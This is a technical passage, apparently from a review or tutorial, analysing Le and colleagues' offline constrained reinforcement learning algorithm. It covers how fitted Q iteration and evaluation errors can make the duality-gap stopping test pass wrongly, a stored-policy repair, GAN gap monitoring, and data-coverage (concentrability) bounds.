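The minus sign is probably a misprint. Textbooks often write the exponentiated gradient factor as exp(−η × loss) for a player who minimises a loss. The multiplier player's loss is −z, so the two minus signs cancel, leaving a plus sign. The published results also fit the plus sign better. In the racing experiment, the mixture violated the braking constraint in the first few rounds and satisfied it later, whereas a rule that reduces the penalty for violations would tend to make them worse. However, Le and colleagues write that their implementation follows the printed steps, so the sign is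 worth checking in the code linked from their project page.

### How many rounds are enough

Le and colleagues' Theorem 4.1 bounds the estimated gap after T rounds:

Û − D̂ ≤ 2B log(m + 1)/(ηT) + 2ηBḠ²,

where Ḡ is a bound on the constraint costs and log is the natural logarithm. The first term shrinks as the rounds go on. The second does not, because with a fixed learning rate the multipliers keep overshooting. A designer who wants a gap of ω can set η = ω/(4BḠ²), which makes the second term ω/2. The first term is then also at most ω/2 once

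T ≥ 16B²Ḡ² log(m + 1)/ω².

Halving the threshold therefore quadruples the bound on the number of rounds, as does doubling the budget. The number of constraints matters much less, since going from one to ten multiplies the bound by about 3.5. For plain gradient descent on the multipliers, the other update Le and colleagues consider, the bound grows in proportion to the number of constraints.

The proof has two parts. The first shows that the multipliers do nearly as well over T rounds as the best fixed multipliers would have done. Le and colleagues take this from the literature on online learning, but it follows in a few lines from the update. Let pₜ = λₜ/B be the shares of the budget, and let Wₜ = Σⱼ pₜ[j] exp(η zₜ[j]) be the number by which the update divides them. Each share starts at 1/(m + 1), so after T updates the share of coordinate i is

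exp(η Σₜ zₜ[i]) / ( (m + 1) · W₁ · W₂ ⋯ W_T ).

A share cannot exceed 1. Taking logarithms gives

η Σₜ zₜ[i] ≤ log(m + 1) + Σₜ log Wₜ.

If no entry of z is larger than Ḡ in size and ηḠ is at most 1, the inequality eˣ ≤ 1 + x + x² implies log Wₜ ≤ η pₜ · zₜ + η²Ḡ². Substitute this, divide by ηT and multiply by B:

B · (average of zₜ[i]) ≤ (average of λₜ · zₜ) + R, where R = B log(m + 1)/(ηT) + ηBḠ².

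The best fixed multipliers put the whole budget on a single coordinate, possibly the slack one, so the left side covers every alternative. Adding the average main cost to both sides turns it into a statement about Lagrangian values. Write L̂ for the Lagrangian computed from FQE estimates. Then

Û ≤ (average of L̂(πₜ, λₜ)) + R.

For the second part, suppose each πₜ is a best response, meaning that it minimises L̂ at λₜ. Then L̂(πₜ, λₜ) is at most L̂(π̃, λₜ). Since L̂ is linear in the multipliers, the average of L̂(π̃, λₜ) over the rounds is L̂(π̃, λ̂), which is D̂. Hence Û − D̂ ≤ R.

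This is half the bound in the theorem. Le and colleagues use the same argument for a generic version of their algorithm, in which the values are exact and any no-regret rule can update the multipliers. For the main algorithm, they bound the distances from L̂(π̂, λ̂) up to Û and down to D̂ separately, and so count R twice. With the tighter bound and η = ω/(2BḠ²), a quarter as many rounds are enough.

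The definition of Ḡ affects the guarantee more than the factor of 2 does. Le and colleagues define Ḡ as the largest constraint cost of a single step, but the proof requires a bound on z, the difference between a discounted total and a limit. With γ = 0.99, that total can be 100 times the cost of one step. The number of rounds depends on the square of Ḡ, so the guarantee may require up to 10,000 times as many rounds as the single-step definition implies.

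Even with the right Ḡ, the theorem requires far more rounds than easy problems need. In the two-policy example, |z| never exceeds 0.6. For a budget of 3 and a threshold of 0.02, the theorem requires about 90,000 rounds with η at 0.0046, but with η = 0.1 and exact values, the test passes after 496. With η = 0.5 it never passes, because the gap levels off at 0.026. The average multiplier settles at 1.065 instead of 1, which keeps the lower value at 0.574 although the mixture approaches the optimum. So when the gap stops falling, a designer should try a smaller learning rate before concluding that the policies are the problem. Le and colleagues did not follow the theorem's formula closely, and used a learning rate of 50 in their grid experiment.

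### When the best responses fall short

The theorem is about the estimated gap, so the FQE estimates need not be accurate, but each πₜ must be an exact best response under them. FQI does not guarantee this, because it fits its own Q-function and picks the action with the lowest Q-value in each state, without ever comparing policies by their FQE values.

In a small problem where the data covers every state-action pair, a table can store one value for each. Each regression then averages over the matching records, and FQI and FQE both use the same estimated transition probabilities. If FQI runs long enough, its policy has the lowest FQE cost. With neural networks, FQI and FQE fit different targets and make different errors, so another policy may well have a lower FQE estimate than πₜ.

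Let eₜ be the amount by which L̂(πₜ, λₜ) exceeds the lowest estimated value that any policy reaches at λₜ, and let ē be its average over the rounds. Then L̂(πₜ, λₜ) is at most L̂(π̃, λₜ) + eₜ, and the second part of the proof gives

Û − D̂ ≤ R + ē.

More rounds and a smaller learning rate reduce R but do not affect ē. If the average shortfall is larger than ω, the theorem no longer guarantees that the algorithm will stop, and it may run forever. Suppose that in the two-policy example FQI always returns versions of policies A and B with the same constraint costs but a main cost 0.1 higher, while the FQI run for the stopping test uses more regressions and finds the original policies. Every mixture then has an upper value of at least 0.7, and the lower value is never above 0.6, so the gap cannot fall below 0.1 or reach a threshold of 0.02.

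In that case the test works as it should, since the mixture's cost really is too high. But if the FQI run for the test has the same defect and returns a wasteful policy, both Û and D̂ are 0.1 too high, and the error cancels in their difference. With η = 0.1, the test passes after 496 rounds, as it did with perfect best responses. The mixture's cost is about 0.11 above the optimum, although a true gap of 0.02 would have limited the excess to 0.02.

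The learner can use the stored estimates to partially check whether π̃ is a best response, with almost no extra computation. If an earlier policy has a lower estimated Lagrangian value at λ̂ than π̃, then π̃ is not a best response, and the learner can use the lower value for D̂. This makes the test stricter, but the check cannot detect a better policy that FQI has never found.

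## How the estimated gap can differ from the true gap

The estimated gap can differ from the true gap for two reasons. FQE can give inaccurate estimates of a policy's costs, which can make the estimated gap too large or too small. FQI can also return a policy that is not a best response, which can only make the gap look smaller than it is.

### The relation between the two gaps

Write Γ̂ = Û − D̂ for the estimated gap. Let ε_FQE be a bound on the error of every FQE value that enters it, which means the main cost and each constraint cost of the stored policies and of π̃, the policy that FQI finds for the stopping test. Let ε_BR be a bound on how far π̃ falls short of a true best response to the average multipliers, so that

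D(λ̂) ≤ L(π̃, λ̂) ≤ D(λ̂) + ε_BR.

The left inequality always holds, because D(λ̂) is the minimum over all policies.

The upper estimate is Û = Ĉ(π̂) + B · v̂. Its first term is off by at most ε_FQE. Each estimated excess is also off by at most ε_FQE, so the largest excess is too, and multiplying it by the budget B makes that error at most Bε_FQE. Û is therefore within (1 + B)ε_FQE of the true upper value U(π̂).

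The lower estimate D̂ is the estimated Lagrangian value of π̃. It adds the main cost to the constraint excesses, weighted by multipliers that sum to at most B, so it is within (1 + B)ε_FQE of L(π̃, λ̂). Le and colleagues use the same factor in their proof when they bound the error of an estimated Lagrangian value. Combined with the inequality above, this places D̂ between D(λ̂) − (1 + B)ε_FQE and D(λ̂) + (1 + B)ε_FQE + ε_BR. Subtracting the lower values from the upper ones gives

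Γ ≤ Γ̂ + 2(1 + B)ε_FQE + ε_BR,

Γ̂ ≤ Γ + 2(1 + B)ε_FQE.

Suppose the budget is 3, every FQE value is within 0.01 of the true value, and the best response is exact. An estimated gap of 0.02 then guarantees a true gap of at most 0.02 + 0.08 = 0.10, where 0.08 is the allowance for evaluation error. Lowering the threshold from 0.02 to 0.01 would reduce this maximum only to 0.09, but would quadruple the bound on the number of rounds. With a budget of 30, the allowance for evaluation error would rise from 0.08 to 0.62.

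These are worst-case bounds, and a designer can sometimes tighten them. The multipliers in the lower estimate sum to ‖λ̂‖, which is known and may be well below B. If the mixture's estimated constraint costs are all at least ε_FQE below their limits, the estimated and true excess are both zero, and the error in the upper estimate is at most ε_FQE. Together, these reduce the evaluation term to (2 + ‖λ̂‖)ε_FQE, or 0.03 in the example if the average multiplier is 1. Some errors also cancel. If FQE overstates the main cost of every policy by the same amount, both estimates rise by that amount and the estimated gap does not change.

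The algorithm computes neither ε_FQE nor ε_BR. Computing ε_FQE exactly would require the true costs, and computing ε_BR would require the true minimum of the Lagrangian.

### Why a poor best response makes the gap look smaller

The term ε_BR appears in only one of the two inequalities. The lower value should be a minimum over all policies, but the algorithm evaluates only the one policy it has found. No policy's true Lagrangian value is below this minimum, D(λ̂), so a bad choice of policy can raise the lower estimate and shrink the estimated gap, but it cannot push the lower estimate below D(λ̂).

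This error is in the wrong direction for a certificate. The proof that a small gap bounds the main cost relies on D(λ̂) being no higher than C*, the best achievable cost within the limits, but the Lagrangian value of an arbitrary policy can be higher than C*. A certificate would need a number known to lie below D(λ̂), which some of the other certification methods try to provide.

Le and colleagues' algorithm computes the lower estimate from π̃ alone, but their proof states the stopping condition using the minimum of the estimated Lagrangian over all policies, without distinguishing the two. If the algorithm could compute that minimum, and the FQE error bound also covered the true best response, ε_BR would drop out of the relation and the remaining error would come only from evaluation.

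In the two-policy example, policy A has a main cost of 0 and a constraint cost of 1, policy B has a main cost of 1 and a constraint cost of 0, the limit is 0.4 and the budget is 3. Suppose FQE is exact. For an even mixture and an average multiplier of 0.9, the true gap is 0.80 − 0.54 = 0.26, with policy A as the best response. If FQI returns policy B instead, the lower estimate is 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.64, and the estimated gap is 0.16. The estimated gap is too small by 0.10, which is exactly how far policy B falls short of the best response. With a threshold of 0.2, the algorithm would stop even though the true gap is still too large.

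### Negative gaps

The same mistake can make the estimated gap negative, which is impossible for a true duality gap. For example, a mixture that puts weight 0.4 on policy A meets the limit exactly, so its upper value is its main cost, 0.6. With an average multiplier of 0.5, the best response is policy A, with a value of 0.3, so the true gap is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. If FQI returns policy B instead, the lower estimate is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 and the estimated gap is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2.

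A negative gap means that π̃ is not the best response according to the FQE estimates. The upper estimate is a maximum over multipliers, so it is at least L̂(π̂, λ̂), the mixture's estimated Lagrangian value at the average multipliers. That value is the average of the stored policies' estimated values. If the lower estimate exceeds the upper one, π̃ has a higher estimated value than this average, so at least one stored policy has a lower estimated value than π̃. In the example, the mixture's value is 0.6 and policy B's is 0.8. FQE is exact there, so the search must have failed. When FQE is inaccurate, π̃ may instead be a true best response whose cost FQE has overstated.

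A negative estimated gap passes the stopping test, Û − D̂ ≤ ω, but it is a reason to suspect an error in FQI or FQE, not a sign of especially good convergence. In this example the returned mixture is optimal, but passing the test does not establish that.

### A search that always returns the same policy

In a more serious failure, the estimated gap stays positive and shrinks as it normally would. Suppose that FQI returns the same policy in every round and every stopping test, whatever the multipliers. The mixture is then just that policy, and the estimated gap is the amount that the multiplier player could still gain against it. The no-regret rule keeps this amount at or below R, the bound from the previous section, which shrinks towards zero with more rounds and a suitable learning rate. The test therefore eventually passes, whichever policy FQI returns.

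If FQI always returns policy B, the multiplier falls towards zero, because policy B's constraint cost is below the limit. With exact evaluation, a learning rate of 0.5 and the plus sign in the update, the estimated gap drops to 0.02 after 224 rounds, while the true gap is 0.97. The algorithm returns policy B, which meets the limit but has a main cost of 1, when 0.6 is achievable.

If FQI always returns policy A, whose constraint cost of 1 exceeds the limit of 0.4 by 0.6, the multiplier rises towards the whole budget of 3. The upper value is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, and the lower estimate, 0.6 times the average multiplier, also approaches 1.8. The estimated gap falls to 0.02 after 232 rounds, while the true gap is 1.99.

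A designer would notice policy A's failure from the estimated constraint cost, which FQE correctly puts at 1. The estimates don't reveal policy B's failure, because the policy satisfies the constraint, the gap has converged, and the learner has no lower-cost policy to compare it with.

### A gap of zero for an unsafe policy

Errors in FQE can make the test give the wrong result even when every best response is exact. Suppose FQE estimates policy A's constraint cost as 0.5 instead of 1 and estimates everything else correctly. Consider the mixture with weight 0.8 on policy A, paired with a multiplier of 2.

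The mixture's main cost is 0.2, and its estimated constraint cost is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which equals the limit. The upper estimate is therefore 0.2. The estimated Lagrangian value is 0 + 2 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 0.2 for policy A and 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2 for policy B. The lower estimate is therefore also 0.2, so the estimated gap is zero.

The true constraint cost of the mixture is 0.8, twice the limit. Its true upper value is 0.2 + 3 × 0.4 = 1.4. The true best response to a multiplier of 2 is policy B, with a value of 0.2, so the lower estimate is correct and the true gap is 1.2. If FQI returns policy B, ε_BR is zero and the whole discrepancy comes from evaluating the mixture. The relation derived above still holds, but with ε_FQE = 0.5 and a budget of 3, it allows a true gap as large as 4, so the bound is too loose to be useful.

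The error has a simple interpretation. Policy B's constraint cost is zero, so FQE has in effect halved the constraint cost of every policy. Halving the costs changes the problem in the same way as doubling the limit:

C(π) + λ(G(π)/2 − 0.4) = C(π) + (λ/2)(G(π) − 0.8).

The learner is solving the game for a limit of 0.8, and the exact solution of that game is the mixture with weight 0.8 on policy A. Stopping FQE too early can by itself cause such an error. With γ = 0.99, 69 regressions capture only half of a constraint cost that accrues at a constant rate. Poor data coverage and a poorly chosen function class can cause similar errors.

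More rounds do not help, because they bring the learner closer to the solution of the game defined by the faulty estimates. The test would even reject the true optimum, which has weight 0.4 on policy A, a multiplier of 1, and a true gap of zero. Under the faulty estimates, its upper value is 0.6 and its lower value is 0.1, so its estimated gap is 0.5.

Comparing the estimated constraint cost with the limit also fails here, because FQE estimates the mixture's cost as 0.4. This direct comparison is generally a better test of safety than the gap, because its error is at most ε_FQE, without the factor 2(1 + B), and it catches the learner that always returns policy A. But it uses the same FQE values as the upper estimate, so it cannot detect an error in them.

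The estimated gap measures how close the players are to equilibrium in the estimated game, whose costs are the FQE values. This measurement is correct only if FQI finds the best response. The gap gives no information about how closely the estimated game resembles the real one.

### Using the stored policies

Checking π̃ against the stored policies, as described earlier, repairs part of the problem. The lower estimate then becomes

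D̂′ = min over π in {π̃, π₁, …, πₜ} of L̂(π, λ̂).

The policies found in earlier stopping tests can join the comparison too, since FQE has evaluated them as well.

The repaired gap, Û − D̂′, is never negative, because the minimum over the stored policies is at most their average, and that average equals L̂(π̂, λ̂), which is at most Û. The second inequality still holds, because every policy in the comparison has an estimated value of at least D(λ̂) − (1 + B)ε_FQE, so the repaired gap cannot exceed the true gap by more than 2(1 + B)ε_FQE. The repair also does not weaken the guarantee that the algorithm will stop, because the bound on the number of rounds compares the stored best responses with an arbitrary policy and so applies whichever policy supplies the minimum.

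The following table shows the effect on each failure.

| Fault | True gap | Estimated gap | Repaired gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FQI returns policy B for the test (weight 0.5, multiplier 0.9) | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| FQI returns policy B for the test (weight 0.4, multiplier 0.5) | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0.30 |
| FQI always returns policy B | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| FQI always returns policy A | 1.99 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
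| FQE halves the constraint cost of policy A | 1.20 | 0 | 0 |

In the first two rows, the mixture already contains policy A, so the repair recovers the true gap. The repair has no effect when FQI has never found the better policy or when the estimates are wrong. In larger problems, it would probably give a partial improvement, because the stored policies were responses to other multipliers and the best of them may still be suboptimal at λ̂.

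The stored policies cannot fully replace the new FQI run, because only a search for new policies can show that the mixture is not optimal. The game restricted to the stored policies is a small linear program, and its solution always has a gap of zero within that restricted game. A learner that had found only policy A could solve this program in the first round and would compute a gap of zero.

Fairlearn, an open-source Python library, implements the fair classification method that Le and colleagues started from, and it reuses stored solutions in two ways. In each round, the main loop gets a classifier and its index as the best response to the current multipliers. The code allows for an index that is already in the mixture, so a stored classifier can serve as the best response. This suggests that the library compares each new classifier with the earlier ones, much as the repair does. By default,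 from the second round on, Fairlearn also solves the linear program over all the classifiers found so far and keeps either this solution or the ordinary average, whichever has the smaller gap.

Fairlearn also ties its default stopping threshold to the precision of the data. The default is proportional to the standard deviation of the first classifier's errors divided by the square root of the number of examples. The Fairlearn documentation describes this as a conservative setting based on the uncertainty in measuring classification error. The same principle would suggest choosing ω in proportion to (1 + B)ε_FQE for an offline policy learner, since a much smaller threshold takes many more rounds and barely improves the guarantee. But ε_FQE has no comparably simple formula, because it depends on the function class and on how well the data covers the new policy's states, and the spread of the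 recorded costs doesn't measure either.

At the end of a run, Fairlearn returns the solution from the round with the smallest gap, which is sensible when the gaps are reliable. An offline learner that did the same with the unrepaired gap would tend to select rounds where FQI failed worst, because those failures make the gap smallest.

### The same weakness in generative adversarial networks

A similar problem arises in training generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, a generator produces artificial data, such as images, and a discriminator tries to distinguish them from real data. The two networks play a game, and each one's loss is a poor guide to progress because it depends on the current opponent. Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*, therefore proposed monitoring the duality gap. To estimate it, they train a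 new discriminator against the current generator and a new generator against the current discriminator, each for a fixed number of steps, starting from the current networks to save time.

Both halves of the GAN gap require a search, but in the constrained problem a formula gives the best multipliers, so only the lower value requires one. In both cases, a search that misses a stronger opponent always makes the gap look smaller. Grnarova and colleagues note that the estimate can therefore become negative in principle, but they report that starting the search from the current networks prevents this in practice.

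*On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training* (Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues, 2020) showed that that starting point causes a different problem. Gradient descent stops wherever the gradient is zero, and training can settle at such a point even though one of the players could still do much better. A search that begins there finds no improvement, so the estimated gap is close to zero. The experiments varied the learning rates and the order of updates to make some GANs converge and others fail. The estimated gap settled near zero in the successful runs, but also when training diverged or the generator produced only a few kinds of output. Some successful runs also gave slightly negative estimates.

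They add random noise to the new network's parameters before the search begins, which helps the search move away from the point where it would otherwise get stuck. With this noise, the gap stayed clearly positive in the failed runs and near zero in the successful ones. An offline policy learner could similarly run FQI from several starting functions and keep the response with the lowest estimated Lagrangian value. As with the stored policies, adding candidates can only make the test stricter.

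Grnarova and colleagues also tried choosing the opponents from snapshots saved during training instead of running a new search. Sidheekh and colleagues object that the worst opponent may never have occurred during training. The stored-policy repair has the same limitation.

The comparison with GANs does not extend to errors in evaluation. A GAN researcher can draw new samples from the generator and score them with any discriminator, so the payoff for a given pair of networks is easy to estimate. Grnarova and colleagues use separate parts of the real data to train the networks, find the opponents and compute the gap, so the final estimate does not reuse the examples used to choose the opponents. Le and colleagues use the same dataset for FQI and FQE. Splitting it would prevent a policy from looking good merely because FQI had fitted the noise in the records used to evaluate it. But if the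 behaviour policy never visited the dangerous states, every part of the dataset would lack them, and FQE on a separate part could still estimate the constraint cost at half its true value.

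## Data coverage and the error of fitted Q evaluation

FQE fits its functions to the recorded states and actions, but its estimate of a policy's cost depends on the states and actions the policy would reach. The bound on the evaluation error ε_FQE therefore includes a concentrability coefficient, which measures the mismatch between the two. This coefficient is small only if the dataset covers every policy the learner might evaluate, which is a much stronger requirement than covering the best policy.

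### The concentrability coefficient

Let μ be the distribution of state-action pairs in the dataset. Draw a starting state and a first action, and let the process run for m steps, with policy π₁ choosing the action after the first step, π₂ after the second, and so on up to π_m. Write p_m for the distribution of the state and action reached at the end. Le and colleagues define

β(m) = sup over π₁, …, π_m of the largest ratio p_m(x, a) / μ(x, a).

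If some sequence of policies reaches a pair with probability 0.2 after five steps, and that pair makes up 1% of the records, then β(5) is at least 20. The policies may differ from step to step, so the supremum covers every way of behaving for m steps. The concentrability coefficient is a weighted average of these numbers:

β_μ = (1 − γ)² Σ m γ^(m−1) β(m), summed over m = 1, 2, 3, …

The weights add up to 1. For γ = 0.9, they are largest at steps 9 and 10, and the weighted average step is 19, so β_μ depends mostly on what policies can reach several steps into an episode.

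The theorems assume that β_μ is finite. In a finite Markov decision process, this requires the behaviour policy to sometimes produce every state-action pair that a sequence of policies can reach, because β(m) is by definition infinite if the data never contain such a pair. Le and colleagues omit this condition when they write that β_μ is finite for any finite Markov decision process. They also bound β_μ by LM when no policy visits any state more than L times as often as the data do and the behaviour policy takes every action with probability above 1/M in every state.

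For the racing car, β_μ is at least 12 even if the data match the distribution over states perfectly. The car has twelve actions, so in each state at least one has probability 1/12 or less under the behaviour policy, and some policy always chooses that action.

### The bound for fitted Q evaluation

Theorem 4.2 of Le and colleagues states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, K regressions give an estimate with

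|Ĉ(π) − C(π)| ≤ γ^(1/2)/(1 − γ)^(3/2) × [ √β_μ (2d + ε) + 2γ^(K/2) C̄/(1 − γ)^(1/2) ].

ε is the statistical error of one regression, measured as a root mean square over the data. d is the inherent Bellman error, which is zero if the function class is closed under the Bellman operator, as the rest of this section assumes. C̄ is the largest possible discounted total cost. The factor √β_μ converts error on the data into error on the states and actions of another policy. The horizon factor in front is 30 for γ = 0.9 and 995 for γ = 0.99. The last term is the error from stopping after K regressions.

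The number of transitions needed for a given ε grows like C̄⁴/ε² times the pseudo-dimension of the function class. Earlier analyses of related algorithms had 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε². The pseudo-dimension measures the flexibility of the class and extends the VC dimension to real-valued functions. For neural networks with piecewise linear units, the known bound on the pseudo-dimension grows slightly faster than the number of weights times the number of layers.

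The constants are too large for the theorem to provide a usable value of ε_FQE. Suppose that γ is 0.9, each step costs at most 1, and β_μ is 12, the lowest value possible with twelve actions. The total cost is then at most 10, and an evaluation error of at most 0.5 requires ε = 0.5/(30 × √12), or about 0.0048. In the version with explicit constants, n must be at least 5,136 C̄⁴/ε² times a sum of logarithms. Before the logarithms, which increase it further, this is more than two trillion transitions, while the racing dataset had about 94,000. The theorem shows which features of the problem make evaluation harder, but a designer who needs a number for ε_FQE has to find it another way.

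### Where the factors come from

The proof first bounds the error of a single regression. In regression k, the average target for a given state and action is (TᵖQₖ₋₁)(x, a), the exact Bellman update of the previous function. Let eₖ = Qₖ − TᵖQₖ₋₁ be the fitted function's error. The expected squared distance between Qₖ and the targets is the variance of the noise in the targets plus the mean square of eₖ, so a function that fits the targets nearly as well as possible must have a small eₖ. A concentration bound that holds for all functions in the class at once then limits the root mean square of eₖ under μ to ε.

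The next step follows the errors from one regression to the next. Since TᵖQᵖ = Qᵖ, the difference Qₖ − Qᵖ equals eₖ plus γ times the expected value of Qₖ₋₁ − Qᵖ at the next state, with the action that π takes there. Substituting this into itself K times and averaging over the starting states gives

Ĉ(π) − C(π) = E₀[e_K] + γ E₁[e_(K−1)] + … + γ^(K−1) E_(K−1)[e₁] + γ^K E_K[Q₀ − Qᵖ],

where E_m is the average over the states and actions that π reaches after m steps. The error of the last regression matters at the start of the episode, and the error of the regression before it matters one step later, with a weight of γ.

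The regressions control the average of eₖ² over μ, while the formula contains averages over the visits of π. Concentrability connects the two, because no pair is more than β(m) times as likely under π after m steps as in the data. So E_m[e²] is at most β(m) times the mean square over the data, and |E_m[e]| is at most √β(m) × ε. For example, suppose a pair makes up 1% of the records and 20% of the visits of π, and the error is 0.1 on this pair and zero elsewhere. The root mean square error is then 0.01 over the data and √20 × 0.01 ≈ 0.045 over the visits.

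Adding up the terms gives

|Ĉ(π) − C(π)| ≤ ε √β̄/(1 − γ) + γ^K C̄, where β̄ = (1 − γ) Σ γᵐ β(m), summed over m = 0, 1, 2, …

This bound is simpler than the theorem and usually tighter. Its horizon factor is 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9. Le and colleagues get 30 because they replace β̄ with β_μ, the coefficient they need for FQI, which multiplies the factor by √(γ/(1 − γ)), or 3. They acknowledge that their assumption is stronger than FQE requires. For a single policy, β(m) can also be the ratio for that policy instead of the supremum over all sequences.

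The difference is even larger for the term that depends on K. With γ = 0.9, C̄ = 10 and 100 regressions, γ^K C̄ is less than 0.0003, but the corresponding term in the theorem is 9.8, almost the whole range of possible costs. The theorem's term is larger because Le and colleagues square the sum before averaging, which turns γ^K into γ^(K/2), and because their last line multiplies this term by the horizon factor, although the line before it does not. The theorem is still valid, but a designer who used it to choose K would run far more regressions than necessary.

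Replacing β̄ by β_μ also leaves out m = 0, the starting state and first action, because the sum in β_μ starts at m = 1. If π begins with an action that the data never contain in the starting state, and no policy can return to that state, β_μ can be finite even though FQE has to extrapolate the value it reports. The theorem therefore needs the additional assumption that the data cover the first step.

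The proof also assumes that the policy π and the function Qₖ₋₁ are fixed in advance and that the records are independent draws. But the algorithm reuses the same records throughout, so π and Qₖ₋₁ depend on them, and the records come from whole trajectories, so they are not independent. Splitting the data would fix the reuse problem. So would a bound that holds for all candidate functions and policies at once, which increases the flexibility term but keeps the dependence on 1/ε².

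### The bound for fitted Q iteration

The corresponding result for FQI, Theorem 4.3, concerns the policy π_K that FQI returns for a single cost. It bounds how much more π_K costs than the best policy for that cost:

C(π_K) − min C(π) ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ)³ × [ √β_μ (2d + ε) + 2γ^(K/2) C̄ ].

For γ = 0.9 the horizon factor is 1,800, sixty times as large as for FQE. In the example above, the two trillion transitions that guarantee an evaluation error of at most 0.5 would guarantee only that the excess cost of π_K is at most 30, which is uninformative because no policy can cost more than 10. The constrained problem can require even more data, because FQI minimises c + λ · g. If each constraint cost has the same range as the main cost and the multiplier budget is 3, the range of the combined cost is four times as large, and the required number of transitions grows by a factor of 4⁴ = 256.

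The proof resembles the one for FQE, except that the Bellman optimality operator selects the action with the lowest estimated Q-value in each regression, so the policy can change between regressions. Errors therefore propagate along two kinds of path, one that follows the optimal policy and another that follows the greedy policies of successive regressions. This is why β(m) allows a different policy at every step. A path of m steps also starts under the final policy and continues under the earlier ones. There are m ways to divide the path between them, which accounts for the factor m in the weights of β_μ.

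One of the three powers of 1/(1 − γ) is avoidable. The last step uses the performance difference lemma, a standard identity for the difference in cost between two policies. The lemma requires only the distance between Q_K and the optimal Q-function, which grows like 1/(1 − γ). Le and colleagues instead insert their bound on the distance between the optimal Q-function and the Q-function of π_K. That distance already includes the effect of acting greedily on a wrong Q_K and grows like 1/(1 − γ)². If every ratio is at most β, including those for the first step, a direct calculation gives a horizon factor of 2/(1 − γ)², or 200 for γ = 0.9.

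### The combination lock

Le and colleagues use the combination lock, an example from Koenig and Simmons (1996), to show what happens without coverage. The states form a chain numbered from 1 to N. One action moves forward one state, and the other returns to state 1. Only the last state has a nonzero reward or cost.

Suppose the chain has 20 states and the behaviour policy goes back half the time. An attempt reaches state 20 only after 19 forward moves in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 524,288. A policy that always moves forward is certain to arrive after 19 steps. Other sequences of policies can be in state 20 at almost any later step, and for γ = 0.9 these steps carry about 0.4 of the total weight in β_μ. The coefficient is therefore over 200,000, and its square root is about 450.

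This becomes a safety problem if state 20 is a hazard that has a constraint cost of 1 and ends the episode. The forward policy then has a discounted constraint cost of 0.9¹⁹ = 0.135, which exceeds a limit of 0.1. There is a 98% chance that none of 10,000 recorded attempts reached state 20, in which case every recorded constraint cost is zero. If FQE starts from zero and stores its values in a table, it then returns exactly zero for the forward policy, with no regression error on the data. Running more regressions or choosing a more flexible function class would not correct this estimate.

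How the records were collected matters more here than how many there are, so a small amount of purposeful data can improve coverage more than a large amount of random behaviour. If 1% of the attempts came from a policy that always moves forward, about one record in 2,000 would be in state 20, and the ratio would drop from over 500,000 to about 2,000.

### Which policies the data must cover

FQE only needs the data to cover the policies it evaluates. Nobody knows in advance which policies these will be, so theorems usually assume coverage of every candidate policy. Le and colleagues assume coverage of every sequence of candidates, because the greedy policy in FQI can change from one iteration to the next.

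Hong, Li and Tewari (2023), in *A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use a weaker condition. They compare the data with the discounted visits of each fixed policy, and the square of their coefficient is the mean ratio over the policy's own visits instead of the largest ratio. Suppose a policy spends 0.1% of its visits on a state-action pair that makes up one in a million records, and its other visits match the data. The largest ratio is 1,000, but the mean is only about 2. The mean is more sensible for an expected cost, since a cost of 1 on that pair adds only 0.001 per step.

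They also drop the requirement that the function class be closed under the Bellman operator. Instead, the class must contain the true Q-function of every candidate policy, and a second function class must contain the density ratio between an optimal policy and the data. Under Slater's condition, their algorithm returns a mixture whose cost and constraint violations are within order ε of the ideal. They calculate that the required number of transitions grows like 1/(1 − γ)⁴, compared with 1/(1 − γ)¹⁰ for the method of Le and colleagues. At γ = 0.9, the second factor is a million times the first. Their sample size also includes the logarithm of the number of candidate policies, so the guarantee covers policies chosen with the same data.

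In the algorithm of Hong and colleagues, the policy player moves first and improves its policy gradually. The multiplier player then responds greedily to that policy, with the same all-or-nothing choice that defines the upper value U. The policy player has to do nearly as well as an optimal policy, and the proof compares the two along the optimal policy's own path, so coverage of that path is enough. The multiplier player's choice depends on whether the current policy exceeds a limit. If the limit is 0.4 and the policy's constraint cost is 0.5, an estimate of 0.3 changes the multiplier from the whole budget to zero. Hong and colleagues therefore use a separate off-policy evaluation method to estimate each constraint cost in every round, which is the only reason they need coverage of all policies. The exponentiated gradient update of Le and colleagues is less abrupt but relies on the same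 estimate, so an estimate on the wrong side of the limit moves the multiplier in the wrong direction.

### Learning from data that cover only an optimal policy

*Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (Hong and Tewari, 2025) removes this requirement by changing how the multiplier player measures the constraint costs. The algorithm searches for a policy π together with a weight w(x, a) for each recorded pair. The weights are meant to make the dataset resemble the visits of a good policy. The multiplier player compares the weighted average of the recorded constraint costs with the limit, without evaluating π.

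For a single cost, written in terms of costs instead of rewards, the central quantity is

M(w, π, f) = (1 − γ) E[ f(x₀, π(x₀)) ] + E_μ[ w(x, a) ( c(x, a) + γ f(x′, π(x′)) − f(x, a) ) ].

The first term is the cost that a candidate Q-function f assigns to π, scaled to a per-step average. The second is a weighted average of the inconsistencies in f from one step to the next. The algorithm searches for the w and π that minimise the maximum of M over f.

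Two properties of M make this work. If f is the true Q-function of π, the second term is zero, so M equals (1 − γ)C(π) for any weights. The opponent can always choose this f if the function class contains it, so the maximum over f is never below the true cost of π. And if w is the true density ratio of π, then M equals (1 − γ)C(π) for any f, so the opponent can do no damage. An optimal policy with its true weights therefore has a maximum equal to its true cost. The returned policy π̂ has the lowest maximum of all, so

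(1 − γ)C(π̂) ≤ max over f of M(ŵ, π̂, f) ≤ (1 − γ)C(π*),

apart from sampling error. The argument uses coverage of π* but not of π̂. The sampling error is proportional to the largest allowed weight, and the algorithm needs a known upper bound on the density ratio of the optimal policy to set this limit.

For the constrained version, Hong and Tewari prove that, under Slater's condition, the returned mixture is nearly optimal and nearly satisfies every constraint, with errors that shrink as one over the square root of the number of transitions. They note that an earlier method by Zhang et al. (2024) relies on the same kind of coverage, but that method also requires an additional function class and knowledge of the data distribution.

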